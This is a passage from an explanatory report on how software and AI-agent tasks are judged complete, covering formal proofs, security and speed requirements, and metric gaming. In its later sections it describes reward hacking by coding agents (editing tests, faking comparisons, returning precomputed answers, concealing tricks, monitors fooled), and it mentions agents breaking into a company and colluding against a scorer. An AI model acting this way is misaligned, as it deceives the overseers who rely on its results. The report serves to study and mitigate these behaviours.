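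One day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean rejects a faulty step of this kind and won't certify later results that depend on it, but without Lean a reader has to catch the error. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof. The withdrawals can't be used to estimate the error rate for that group, because specialists had hardly begun to read those results.

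A proof in Lean doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is right. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with both a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, compared the two and found that they differ. For instance, one estimate is stronger in OpenAI's paper than in the corresponding Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

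If Hansen is right, the problem is solved and the checker worked as intended, but the people who wanted it solved have so far gained little. Mathematicians hoped that a solution would give them new tools for understanding fluids. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. A machine can check the theorem but not whether people have learned from it, and the formal statement of the problem didn't require that they learn anything.

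Lean also can't check whether a result is important. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

### What the successful cases share

In most of these cases, people could specify what they wanted without describing anyone's tastes or habits. CompCert's developers were preserving the meaning of programs in C, an existing language. A mathematical theorem is a specification that people have often agreed on for decades. Trains on a Métro line must not collide, and that requirement doesn't change as passengers get used to the trains. These tasks are close to Lehman's S-type programs, so we can infer little from their success about a payroll system that alters the behaviour of the staff it pays.

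The goal also has to stay fixed long enough to justify the work of proving that the program meets it. When developers change the program, they may have to repair the proof as well. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016), who verified Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, described this "reverification" as inevitable in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*. AI systems could make a fixed goal considerably less necessary, because an agent can attempt the repair overnight at little cost.

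If proofs became easier to produce, most of the remaining work would then be in the specification, at least for small tasks. The seL4 team spent several times as long on proof as on programming. On CLEVER, the agents could usually find a proof, and wrong specifications were the bigger problem. In mathematics, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model needed 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and only 17 more to formalise and verify the solution. The evidence doesn't yet extend to large programs. Bursuc and colleagues' tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, and in a real system somebody would also have to test the unverified code around the verified part, which is where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs.

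Agents can make specifying easier too. They can break a program on purpose and check whether it still meets the specification, or work out surprising consequences of a clause and show them to the requester. For Django's date bug, a formal specification would have needed a symbol for the moment from which to count the 50 years, so its author would have had to answer Reschke's question. Proof would also have exposed the 55-day mismatch between the code and the standard, but somebody would still have had to find out what senders mean by "69".

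Amazon's engineers avoided much of this difficulty by specifying only part of what they wanted. A rule that the database must never lose data is far shorter than a full description of a good database, and still applies as the product changes. The invoice team could do the same with the short rule about permissions. An agent could prove that the team's faulty export meets its second criterion for every account and every pair of dates, but could not prove that it meets the permissions rule. But the team would have to think of that rule first, and once it had, an ordinary test would probably have found the fault too.

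## Security, speed and maintainability: requirements without a natural end point

The permissions rule for the invoice export is short and easy to test. Customers often ask for something broader, such as an export that is secure, a site that is fast, or code that is easy to change. Security, speed and maintainability are *quality attributes*, which describe how well a system works rather than which tasks it performs. Someone working on one can nearly always do a little more, so it is hard to say when they should stop.

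### What counts as a quality attribute

Engineers usually call such requirements "non-functional". Glinz surveyed definitions of the term in *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007) and found no agreement about what it covered. He proposed that a non-functional requirement is either an attribute or a constraint. In his scheme, attributes include performance requirements, which concern speed or volume, and requirements for specific qualities such as reliability or security. A constraint narrows the choice of solutions further, for instance by requiring a particular programming language.

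The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (2023) lists nine characteristics of product quality: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety, which is new in this edition. The list helps people notice what a specification has left out, but it sets no limits. For example, the standard defines good "time behaviour" as response times and throughput that meet the requirements, so somebody still has to choose the numbers.

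Some researchers doubt that non-functional requirements are a distinct class. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) examined 11 specifications from five companies. After splitting compound requirements into single ones, they classified 530 that the companies had labelled as non-functional or as concerning quality. About 75% described what the system does, such as decoding a railway message within a set number of seconds or making online help available. The researchers conclude that teams can handle many of these requirements in the same way as functional ones.

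This is probably right for the requirements they classified, but they had first excluded 56 of the original 346, some because they were too vague to understand. Vague requirements cause the most trouble as completion conditions. *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* (2016), the same researchers' survey of 103 practitioners, found that teams do treat the two kinds differently in practice, for example in testing. Eckhardt and colleagues also cite interviews in which software architects claimed to have met most non-functional requirements by the end of a project, although they had validated only a few kinds.

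### Why there is no obvious place to stop

Speed comes in degrees, and no particular response time marks the point at which an export becomes fast. If a programmer cuts an export from 80 seconds to 20, users would still prefer 5. Sorting a list, by contrast, is finished once the list is in order.

Attributes also conflict. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Django's password check. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and checking one is deliberately made to take noticeable computing time. When an account has no usable password, Django runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. A coding agent wrote a version that immediately returned "false" for these accounts. The answer was correct and came sooner, so a team that measured only speed would have preferred this version, but an attacker could now time the responses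 to work out which usernames exist.

Security is also hard to finish because it requires the absence of vulnerabilities. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) includes a calculator that receives a sum as text from a user. The easiest way to build it is to run the text as program code. It then returns 5 for "2 + 3", but an attacker can send a harmful command instead of a sum. The calculator is secure only if no input can cause harm, and failed attacks can't prove that.

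Maintainability depends on what changes a product will need later, which nobody knows when it is delivered. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a summary of the standard, describes maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. Suppose a payroll program keeps its tax rates in a single table. It will be easy to maintain if the government changes the rates every year, but perhaps not if it introduces different rules for each region.

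### Ways to make an attribute checkable

How people can check a requirement depends on how they word it, as Glinz shows with three versions of the same security need:

| Wording | How someone could check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system prevents any unauthorised access to customer data | No direct check, so people have to judge | How much protection is enough |
| An unauthorised person's chance of getting access is below 1 in 100,000 | Measurement | Which attackers and methods count |
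| The database admits only users authorised by user name and password | Review, test or proof | What happens when someone steals a password |

The version with a probability is very hard to use, although it looks precise. Even if every attack had the same independent chance of success, a tester would need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 100,000. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chance of success does not stay the same. The version about passwords is the easiest to check, and by the usual definitions it has become a functional requirement. It also demands less than the original, because a thief with a stolen password satisfies the rule.

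In 1992, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon offered a way to work with the vaguer wording by treating non-functional requirements as goals that a design decision can help or hinder but never completely achieve. Researchers now call these *softgoals*. Meeting a softgoal well enough is called *satisficing* it, a term borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. For the password check, a developer would record that the fake check helps security but slows the system somewhat, and explain why the slowdown is acceptable. The record gives a later reader or agent a reason not to remove the delay as an inefficiency, but somebody still has to judge what is good enough.

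A *quality scenario*, a device from textbooks on software architecture, replaces some of that judgement with a measurement. It describes a stimulus, the conditions, the response and a response measure. For the invoice team, the stimulus would be a user's request, the conditions a normal working day, the response a complete file, and the measure the limit of two minutes for 100,000 invoices. A scenario for maintainability might be that a programmer who is new to the code has to add a second currency within two days without breaking any existing test. The team can run this trial before delivery, but it covers only one of the changes that might be needed later.

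For a service that runs continuously, teams often set a *service-level objective*, a numerical target for how well the service performs over a period. The *error budget* is the amount of failure that the target allows. Google's engineers popularised using this budget to decide what to do next. The team can risk releasing new features while some of the budget remains, but once it runs out, the team postpones risky releases and works on reliability.

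Such an objective has two layers, a requirement and a second requirement for how well the system must fulfil the first. Li, Horkoff and colleagues (2014) proposed a language for non-functional requirements that includes the second kind. For example, "the page loads within a second" is an ordinary requirement, and "on 95% of occasions" sets how reliably the system must meet it.

### What the numbers leave out

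Suppose the owner of the invoicing service asks for a fast site. The team could turn this into a *percentile threshold* by requiring that at least 95% of requests in each 30-day month receive a complete response within one second. Out of a million requests, at least 950,000 would have to meet the limit. To check this, the team sorts the month's response times, sets aside the slowest 5%, and confirms that the longest remaining time is no more than one second.

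The other 50,000 requests may take any length of time. They may all come from the largest customer, who would then find the site slow every day while the team met its target. Ordinary users may also see delays on more than 5% of pages. If a page needs 20 requests, and each independently has a 5% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Slow requests tend to come in clusters, so the real share of slow pages would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. The team could add a limit for the slowest 1% or for each customer.

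Availability targets have similar gaps. A target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The site would meet it with 43 separate one-minute outages that hardly anyone notices, or with a single 43-minute outage on the afternoon when accountants have to file their clients' taxes. Depending on how the team defines downtime, the site might also meet the target in a month when it stayed up but the export didn't work.

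The number in a requirement may have little to do with what users need. Eckhardt and colleagues studied a financial specification whose minimum availability came with the explanation, "That is the current value." Requiring the current value is a reasonable way to stop a service from getting worse, but that value could be much too low, or higher than anyone would pay for.

### Code that works but is insecure

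Vero et al. and Zhao et al. each tested security separately from function and found that AI-written programs often work correctly but are still open to attack.

Vero and colleagues asked 11 language models to write the server side of small web applications. They combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, then ran functional tests and real attacks on the resulting programs. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs, passing the functional tests on about 60% of tasks. On average, the researchers successfully attacked about half of each model's working programs. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the most programs that both worked and withstood the attacks, but did so on only 35% of tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

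One of their comparisons is still useful for people who write specifications. When they replaced a plain-language description with a precise specification of the program's interface, the share of programs that worked rose by 5.8 to 9.6 percentage points across three models, but the share that was both working and secure rose by only 1.9 to 3.9 points. That is roughly what one would expect if the additional working programs were about as vulnerable as the rest. The specification described the functions more exactly, but it didn't mention security and did little to improve it.

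Zhao and colleagues tested agents on larger projects, with more recent models. Each of their 186 tasks was based on a security flaw that people had introduced into an open-source Python project and later fixed. They removed the flawed feature and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. They ran three kinds of agent software with Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

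The combination that passed the most functional tests was Claude 4 Sonnet with software called SWE-agent. Its solutions worked on 57.0% of the tasks, but were also secure on only 11.8%, so a user who accepted every working solution would have accepted a known type of flaw about four times in five. This was despite a general reminder to consider security. More specific guidance helped a little:

| Guidance to the agent | Working | Working and secure |
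|---|---|---|
| A general reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| The agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| The researchers name the type of weakness to avoid | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even when the task named the type of weakness to avoid, the number of working and secure solutions rose only from 22 to 28. Some solutions became secure, but others that had met both requirements stopped working. A task that names a weakness to avoid evidently also needs a test for it.

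These figures don't show how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human programmer had already got wrong, so the tasks were unusually easy to get wrong, and they did not compare the agents with people attempting the same tasks for the first time. But their tests check mainly for the flaw that people had found and fixed, so a solution that passed could contain others.

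It is also unclear how much newer models have improved. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro passed the functional tests about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four models solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure more often (30.4% against 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of agent software). Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the study, came out in November 2025, and the rates for later models could be quite different.

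### Complexity after teams adopt Cursor

Evidence on maintainability is less direct, because researchers can't test how easily people will change a program next year. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured the complexity of code instead. It compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The study looked at how each group changed over time to try to separate Cursor's effect from trends that affected all the projects.

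The adopters added far more code in the first two months, but then returned to about their earlier pace. Two other changes lasted. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30.3% on average, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 41.6%. (Their discussion gives about 25% for the latter.)

Both measures are totals for all the code, so much of the increase came from the projects growing. After He and colleagues adjusted for size and other trends, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. That smaller figure is better evidence that the code itself had become harder to follow. The complexity measure was designed for human-written code, though, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit AI-written code.

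The study has no data on which models the developers used or how much of the code an agent wrote. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The study therefore describes an early period of working with agents, and it can't show whether better instructions or later models would have prevented the increase.

### When a threshold ends the work

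A threshold bounds a task if someone can measure the result when the work is finished and the requester has agreed not to ask for anything better. The two-minute limit on the export meets both conditions, provided the team also specifies the server and the load. An agent can run the export, see that it takes 95 seconds, and stop.

The limit is not enough on its own, because improving one attribute can worsen another. An agent could make the export faster by leaving out the permissions check, even if it wasn't trying to game the limit. The completion condition should therefore include the permissions test and cover any other property that the faster version must preserve.

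Nobody can check a monthly target of 99.9% availability on the day the agent finishes, and the target applies again every month. The team mainly uses it to decide what to work on next. If the site fails for 50 minutes on a Tuesday, the team can give an agent the bounded task of finding the cause and writing a test that reproduces it, but people or monitoring software still have to watch the site the following month.

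Security needs both bounded tasks and later reviews. An agent can finish "block these 40 known attacks without breaking the existing tests," but not "make the site secure," because even after it has blocked all 40, somebody may discover another attack, or a new feature may make an old one possible. A requester can use the list as the agent's completion condition, but also has to decide who will review the site next and which events should prompt an earlier review.

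## Gaming of completion measures by teams and by coding agents

Dropping the permissions check to speed up the invoice export could be an honest mistake, but people and AI systems also sometimes *game* a measure, which means raising the number without doing the work it is meant to measure. There are good reasons to expect software teams to do this, though much of the evidence is anecdotal. The evidence about coding agents is better because researchers can give many agents the same task and read a record of what each one did.

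### Why a target can spoil a measure

Suppose a company notices that its best programmers also close the most tickets (recorded requests for fixes and features), so it starts paying programmers a bonus for each one they close. Programmers then pick the easiest tickets and split large ones into several, and the count no longer shows who does the best work. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, described this kind of failure in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later and broader paraphrase.

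The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. He thought achievement tests could be useful under normal teaching, but that once high scores became the goal, the tests would give misleading results and damage the teaching.

Neither statement explains when the damage will be large. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

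A programmer works 40 hours a week and divides them between closing tickets, at one an hour, and checking her work. The company can count tickets but can't see how carefully she checks. Each ticket is worth $10 to the company for every hour of checking she does that week, so if she spends a hours on tickets and b hours on checking, the company gains 10ab dollars. She takes some pride in her work and values the company's gain as though she received 1% of it. If the company pays a bonus of w dollars per ticket, she chooses a and b to maximise

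0.1ab + wa, where a + b = 40.

Replacing b with 40 − a and solving gives a = 20 + 5w, up to the full 40 hours.

| Bonus per ticket | Tickets closed | Hours of checking | Company's gain before bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | $4,000 |
| $2 | 30 | 10 | $3,000 |
| $4 | 40 | 0 | $0 |

The $2 bonus raises the ticket count by half and lowers the company's gain by a quarter. The worker hasn't faked anything, but she now loses $2 in bonus pay for every hour she spends checking.

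If the company could also measure checking and paid the same for an hour of it, she would go back to dividing her week equally. When it can't measure checking, a flat salary is better than either bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain fixed wages even in jobs with good, objective output measures and workers who respond strongly to incentive pay. The company might still gain from paying the bonus if unchecked tickets were worth a lot, or if the bonus persuaded her to work longer hours.

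Robert Austin applied similar reasoning to organisations in his 1996 book *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*. He argued that when managers reward people on a partial measure, the number can improve while real performance gets worse, as in the table. He also distinguished measuring to motivate people from measuring only for information, which matters for how software teams use their numbers.

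### Velocity, story points and coverage targets

Many agile teams estimate the size of each item in *story points*, a scale that each team sets for itself. A team's *velocity* is the number of points it completes in a cycle. Suppose the invoice team gives a typical feature 3 points and completes ten per cycle, for a velocity of 30, and a manager then asks for 36. The team could work faster, or it could give the same features 4 points each and reach 40 without any extra work. The manager would find this hard to dispute, because a story point has no fixed meaning outside the team.

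A coverage target, which sets the share of the code that tests must run, leaves a different loophole. A programmer can write a test that runs the whole invoice export but doesn't check the resulting file. Coverage rises, but the test fails only if the export crashes.

Programmers tell many stories about both tricks, but the stories don't show how many teams use them, and people are probably more likely to repeat a story about a foolish target than one about a target that worked. A rise in velocity after a manager sets a target isn't proof of gaming either, since the team may have improved or had easier work that month. The studies of coverage and fault detection don't show whether targets lead to gaming, because they compare test suites rather than teams with and without a target.

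These measures are reasonably defensible when a team uses them for its own planning. If the invoice team completed 29, 31 and 30 points in its last three cycles, it can plan for about 30 in the next. This works even if nobody outside the team understands the points, provided the team estimates consistently. Inflating the estimates would gain the team nothing and could spoil its forecast. Similarly, a programmer who reads a coverage report to find untested code has no reason to write an empty test.

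Austin was wary of relying on this, because people who supply figures for planning can't be sure a manager won't later judge them by those figures. A manager who wants teams to report velocity honestly probably has to keep the figures out of performance reviews and comparisons between teams.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer emailed the engineers in June 2025 with a goal of doubling productivity within a year through AI. The email named merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure, a count that programmers could easily have inflated. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

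The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that adopting and continuing to use AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5.

He and colleagues looked for gaming in several ways. Output changed little soon after the email, when developers reacting to the target should have changed their habits whether or not they used AI. The larger rise began when each developer started using AI, and it kept growing for months. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting one change into several would have made pull requests smaller. Features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so developers were not simply adding routine chores.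 Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The size check is the least convincing of these, since AI tools can produce a long change almost as easily as a short one. The timing is stronger evidence, although it can't rule out that developers took up AI and started splitting their work in the same month. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against gaming, but say the results don't show what the extra code was worth. Some of the added bug fixes, for instance, may have repaired faults in newly written AI code.

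The target also did not capture a large change in how the company reviewed pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not withdraw merged changes more often, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and any slow loss of maintainability.

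As with the programmer's bonus, the counted work grew while the uncounted work became thinner, but the target may have had little to do with it. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so reviewers would probably have fallen behind even without a target. The study can't separate the email's effect from that of other company-wide changes at the same time.

### Much more code and a few more releases

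Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a larger gap between activity and results among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. They then estimated the combined effect of adopting automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

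| What the researchers counted | Estimated level after adoption, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. People still have to review changes and decide what to release, and more code doesn't replace that effort. The pattern fits a model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means AI output is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage.

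The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether users need more time to find them.

A gap between activity and outcome does not by itself show gaming, which means raising a count in ways that defeat its purpose. A developer who writes ten times as much code but publishes only one more release may be waiting for a reviewer, adding more to each release, or trying out ideas that don't work. Gaming would be the likely explanation if, for example, a company paid a bonus for 30 pull requests a month and many developers then submitted exactly 30, including trivial ones to reach the total.

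### Coding agents that pass impossible tests

With coding agents, researchers can create this kind of evidence deliberately by setting tasks that honest work can't pass. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. An honest but faulty patch that weak tests happen to accept isn't reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the two by how the agent passed, so retrieving the original fix or modifying the tests counts as reward hacking.

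*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmark tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the description implied that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test required 3. A second version of each task kept the original check and added a contradictory one, so that no ordinary program could satisfy both. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

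On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% when one value in the tests was altered and 54% when the tests contained contradictory checks. On 103 smaller programming problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. In one Django task, a test required the same error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote an error code object that compared as equal to any string.

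The more capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where tests seldom contradict the request so directly. An agent might also have concluded that the test was right and the description out of date, as happens in real projects. That explanation is plausible when one value differs, but it is hard to accept for a program by Claude Sonnet 3.7 that counted how many times the test had called it so that it could give a different answer the second time.

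METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports similar behaviour on tasks that were not made impossible. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks. This was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and it happened in every run of one of those tasks. METR suspects that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because agents could read the whole scoring program.

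In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program found the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and prevented the scorer from measuring the real running time. METR then asked the model ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, the model consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted.

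Reward hacking is still common in newer tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% across task types, so the average reflects the shortcuts available more than agents' usual behavior.

### Three time horizons for one model

The treatment of cheating can change a measurement of an AI system more than twentyfold. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

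| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | METR gives none |

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

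METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

Cheating rates also depend on what researchers count as cheating, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) treats every edit to the test files as reward hacking, even if the agent's program is correct. METR counted runs in which o3 tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, while admitting that this might not really be cheating.

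In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the incident, agents also worked together for days to trick their evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary by one of the investigators.

### How agents differ from people

A programmer may game a target for money or a better performance review. A coding agent receives no bonus, and METR points out that its evaluations don't reward the model either. An agent that games a target probably learned to do so in training, when developers rewarded high scores, and carried the habit over to similar tasks.

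People with an incentive to cheat don't always do so. METR paid human testers for good scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people had easier ways to cheat. For example, in rare cases testers failed to start the clock on time, which an agent couldn't do.

Teams and agents also have different opportunities for gaming. A team can inflate its velocity just by estimating its work generously, whereas an agent usually has to find a weakness in a test. But an agent can try many approaches quickly, and feedback on failed attempts helps it cheat as well as solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents submit repeatedly raised their average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

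Gaming should be easier to detect in agents than in teams, because software can record every command an agent runs. METR noted that o3 often described its tricks openly, whereas a team is unlikely to write down its decision to count a 3-point feature as 4 points.

A person or a program still has to read the record. *BenchShield* (2026) identified reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs. The agents had done legitimate work before they exploited a weakness, so inspecting the files at the start or the answer at the end missed it. Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating on the smaller problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger projects. In one case, an agent kept the behaviour it had been told to replace and described this as support for existing users, and the monitor accepted the explanation. It isn't clear whether the agent was deceptive or had misunderstood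 the task.

The openness that METR saw in o3 may not last. METR's 2026 evaluation lists concealing misbehaviour among the undesirable tendencies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which remedies worked

Zhong and colleagues tested several remedies on the tasks with contradictory checks:

| Remedy | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, small problems | 92% | 1% |
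| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, larger projects | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, larger projects | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | o3, larger projects | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told agents to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to shape the code to pass it. These instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small problems, but o3 still cheated on 33% of them. On the larger projects, letting agents end the run immediately by submitting a short request for human help reduced cheating far more than the instructions did. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a requester can't assume that it will work with every model.

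Telling a model not to cheat often fails to prevent cheating. METR tested four additions to the instructions for one task, with 20 runs each, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Even when METR presented the task as helping scientists with real-world research, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to set up a project with a missing component and made a replacement so that the project's tests would pass. An explicit rule against making replacements reduced the behavior but did not stop it.

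Hiding the tests worked best in *ImpossibleBench*, reducing successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks. An agent that can't see a test may fail it unfairly, like the agents that didn't know about `get_annotation`. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss. This was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. However, read-only access didn't stop agents from writing code that recognised a particular test.

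A requester can give the agent some tests to read and keep others hidden. If the agent passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the requester has reason to inspect its code, but not proof of cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* describes a benchmark that uses the term "reward hacking gap" for the difference between the two pass rates, but whose hidden tests check how features work together. An honest agent could easily get that wrong too.

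For teams, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, on the same logic as paying the programmer for both checking and tickets. Their study didn't test this, and reviewers could meet a target for comments by writing pointless ones.

Developers have also tried to prevent reward hacking during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes agents that downloaded a published fix instead of working out their own. In response, the developers added training data, changed the training environments, and ran audits throughout training. *The Verification Horizon* describes similar changes to environments, which reduced how much agents could gain from several known leaks. It also describes a monitor that checks for suspicious behaviour during training.

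METR warns against using such a monitor only to punish the model. A penalty discourages the tricks the monitor catches but makes the tricks it misses relatively more rewarding. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fixing them. It adds that if blatant cheating disappeared, researchers would have to look more carefully for subtler forms before concluding that the problem was solved.

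## Unstated requirements in tasks given to AI systems

An agent can follow a request honestly, without gaming any test, and still produce the wrong thing because the request left out something the requester cares about. A task description is *underspecified* when it permits several results, some of which the requester would reject. The four acceptance criteria for the invoice export were underspecified because they permitted a file that showed sales clerks one another's invoices.

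### Four responses to one request

Suppose the owner of the invoicing service tells an agent to "remind customers about unpaid invoices." She hasn't said how late a payment must be, how many reminders to send, or what to do when a customer disputes the bill.

The agent can guess without telling the owner. It might set up a nightly email to everyone with an unpaid invoice, including customers whose payment isn't due for three weeks, and the owner would find out when those customers complained. The agent can also build the same thing but report its assumption that every unpaid invoice is overdue. If the owner reads the report, she can correct the rule before she switches the emails on.

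If the agent asks when the first reminder should go out and whether disputed invoices should get one, the owner might answer "after seven days" and "no". Answering takes her a minute, or delays the work by a day if she is travelling. The agent can also stop: it might find that the service keeps no record of disputes, report that it can't tell which invoices to leave out, and send nothing. Stopping makes sense here because nobody can recall an email, but the reminders still haven't gone out.

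The best response to a missing requirement depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how busy the person is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human. Each can search old records for the requirement, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or submit a question. In this model, giving agents more independent work can lead them to ask sooner, probably because they can keep busy while they wait. These earlier questions increase the demand on the human.

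### What models guess correctly

AI models quite often guess unstated requirements correctly without asking. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's 20 requirements and checked whether three models met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

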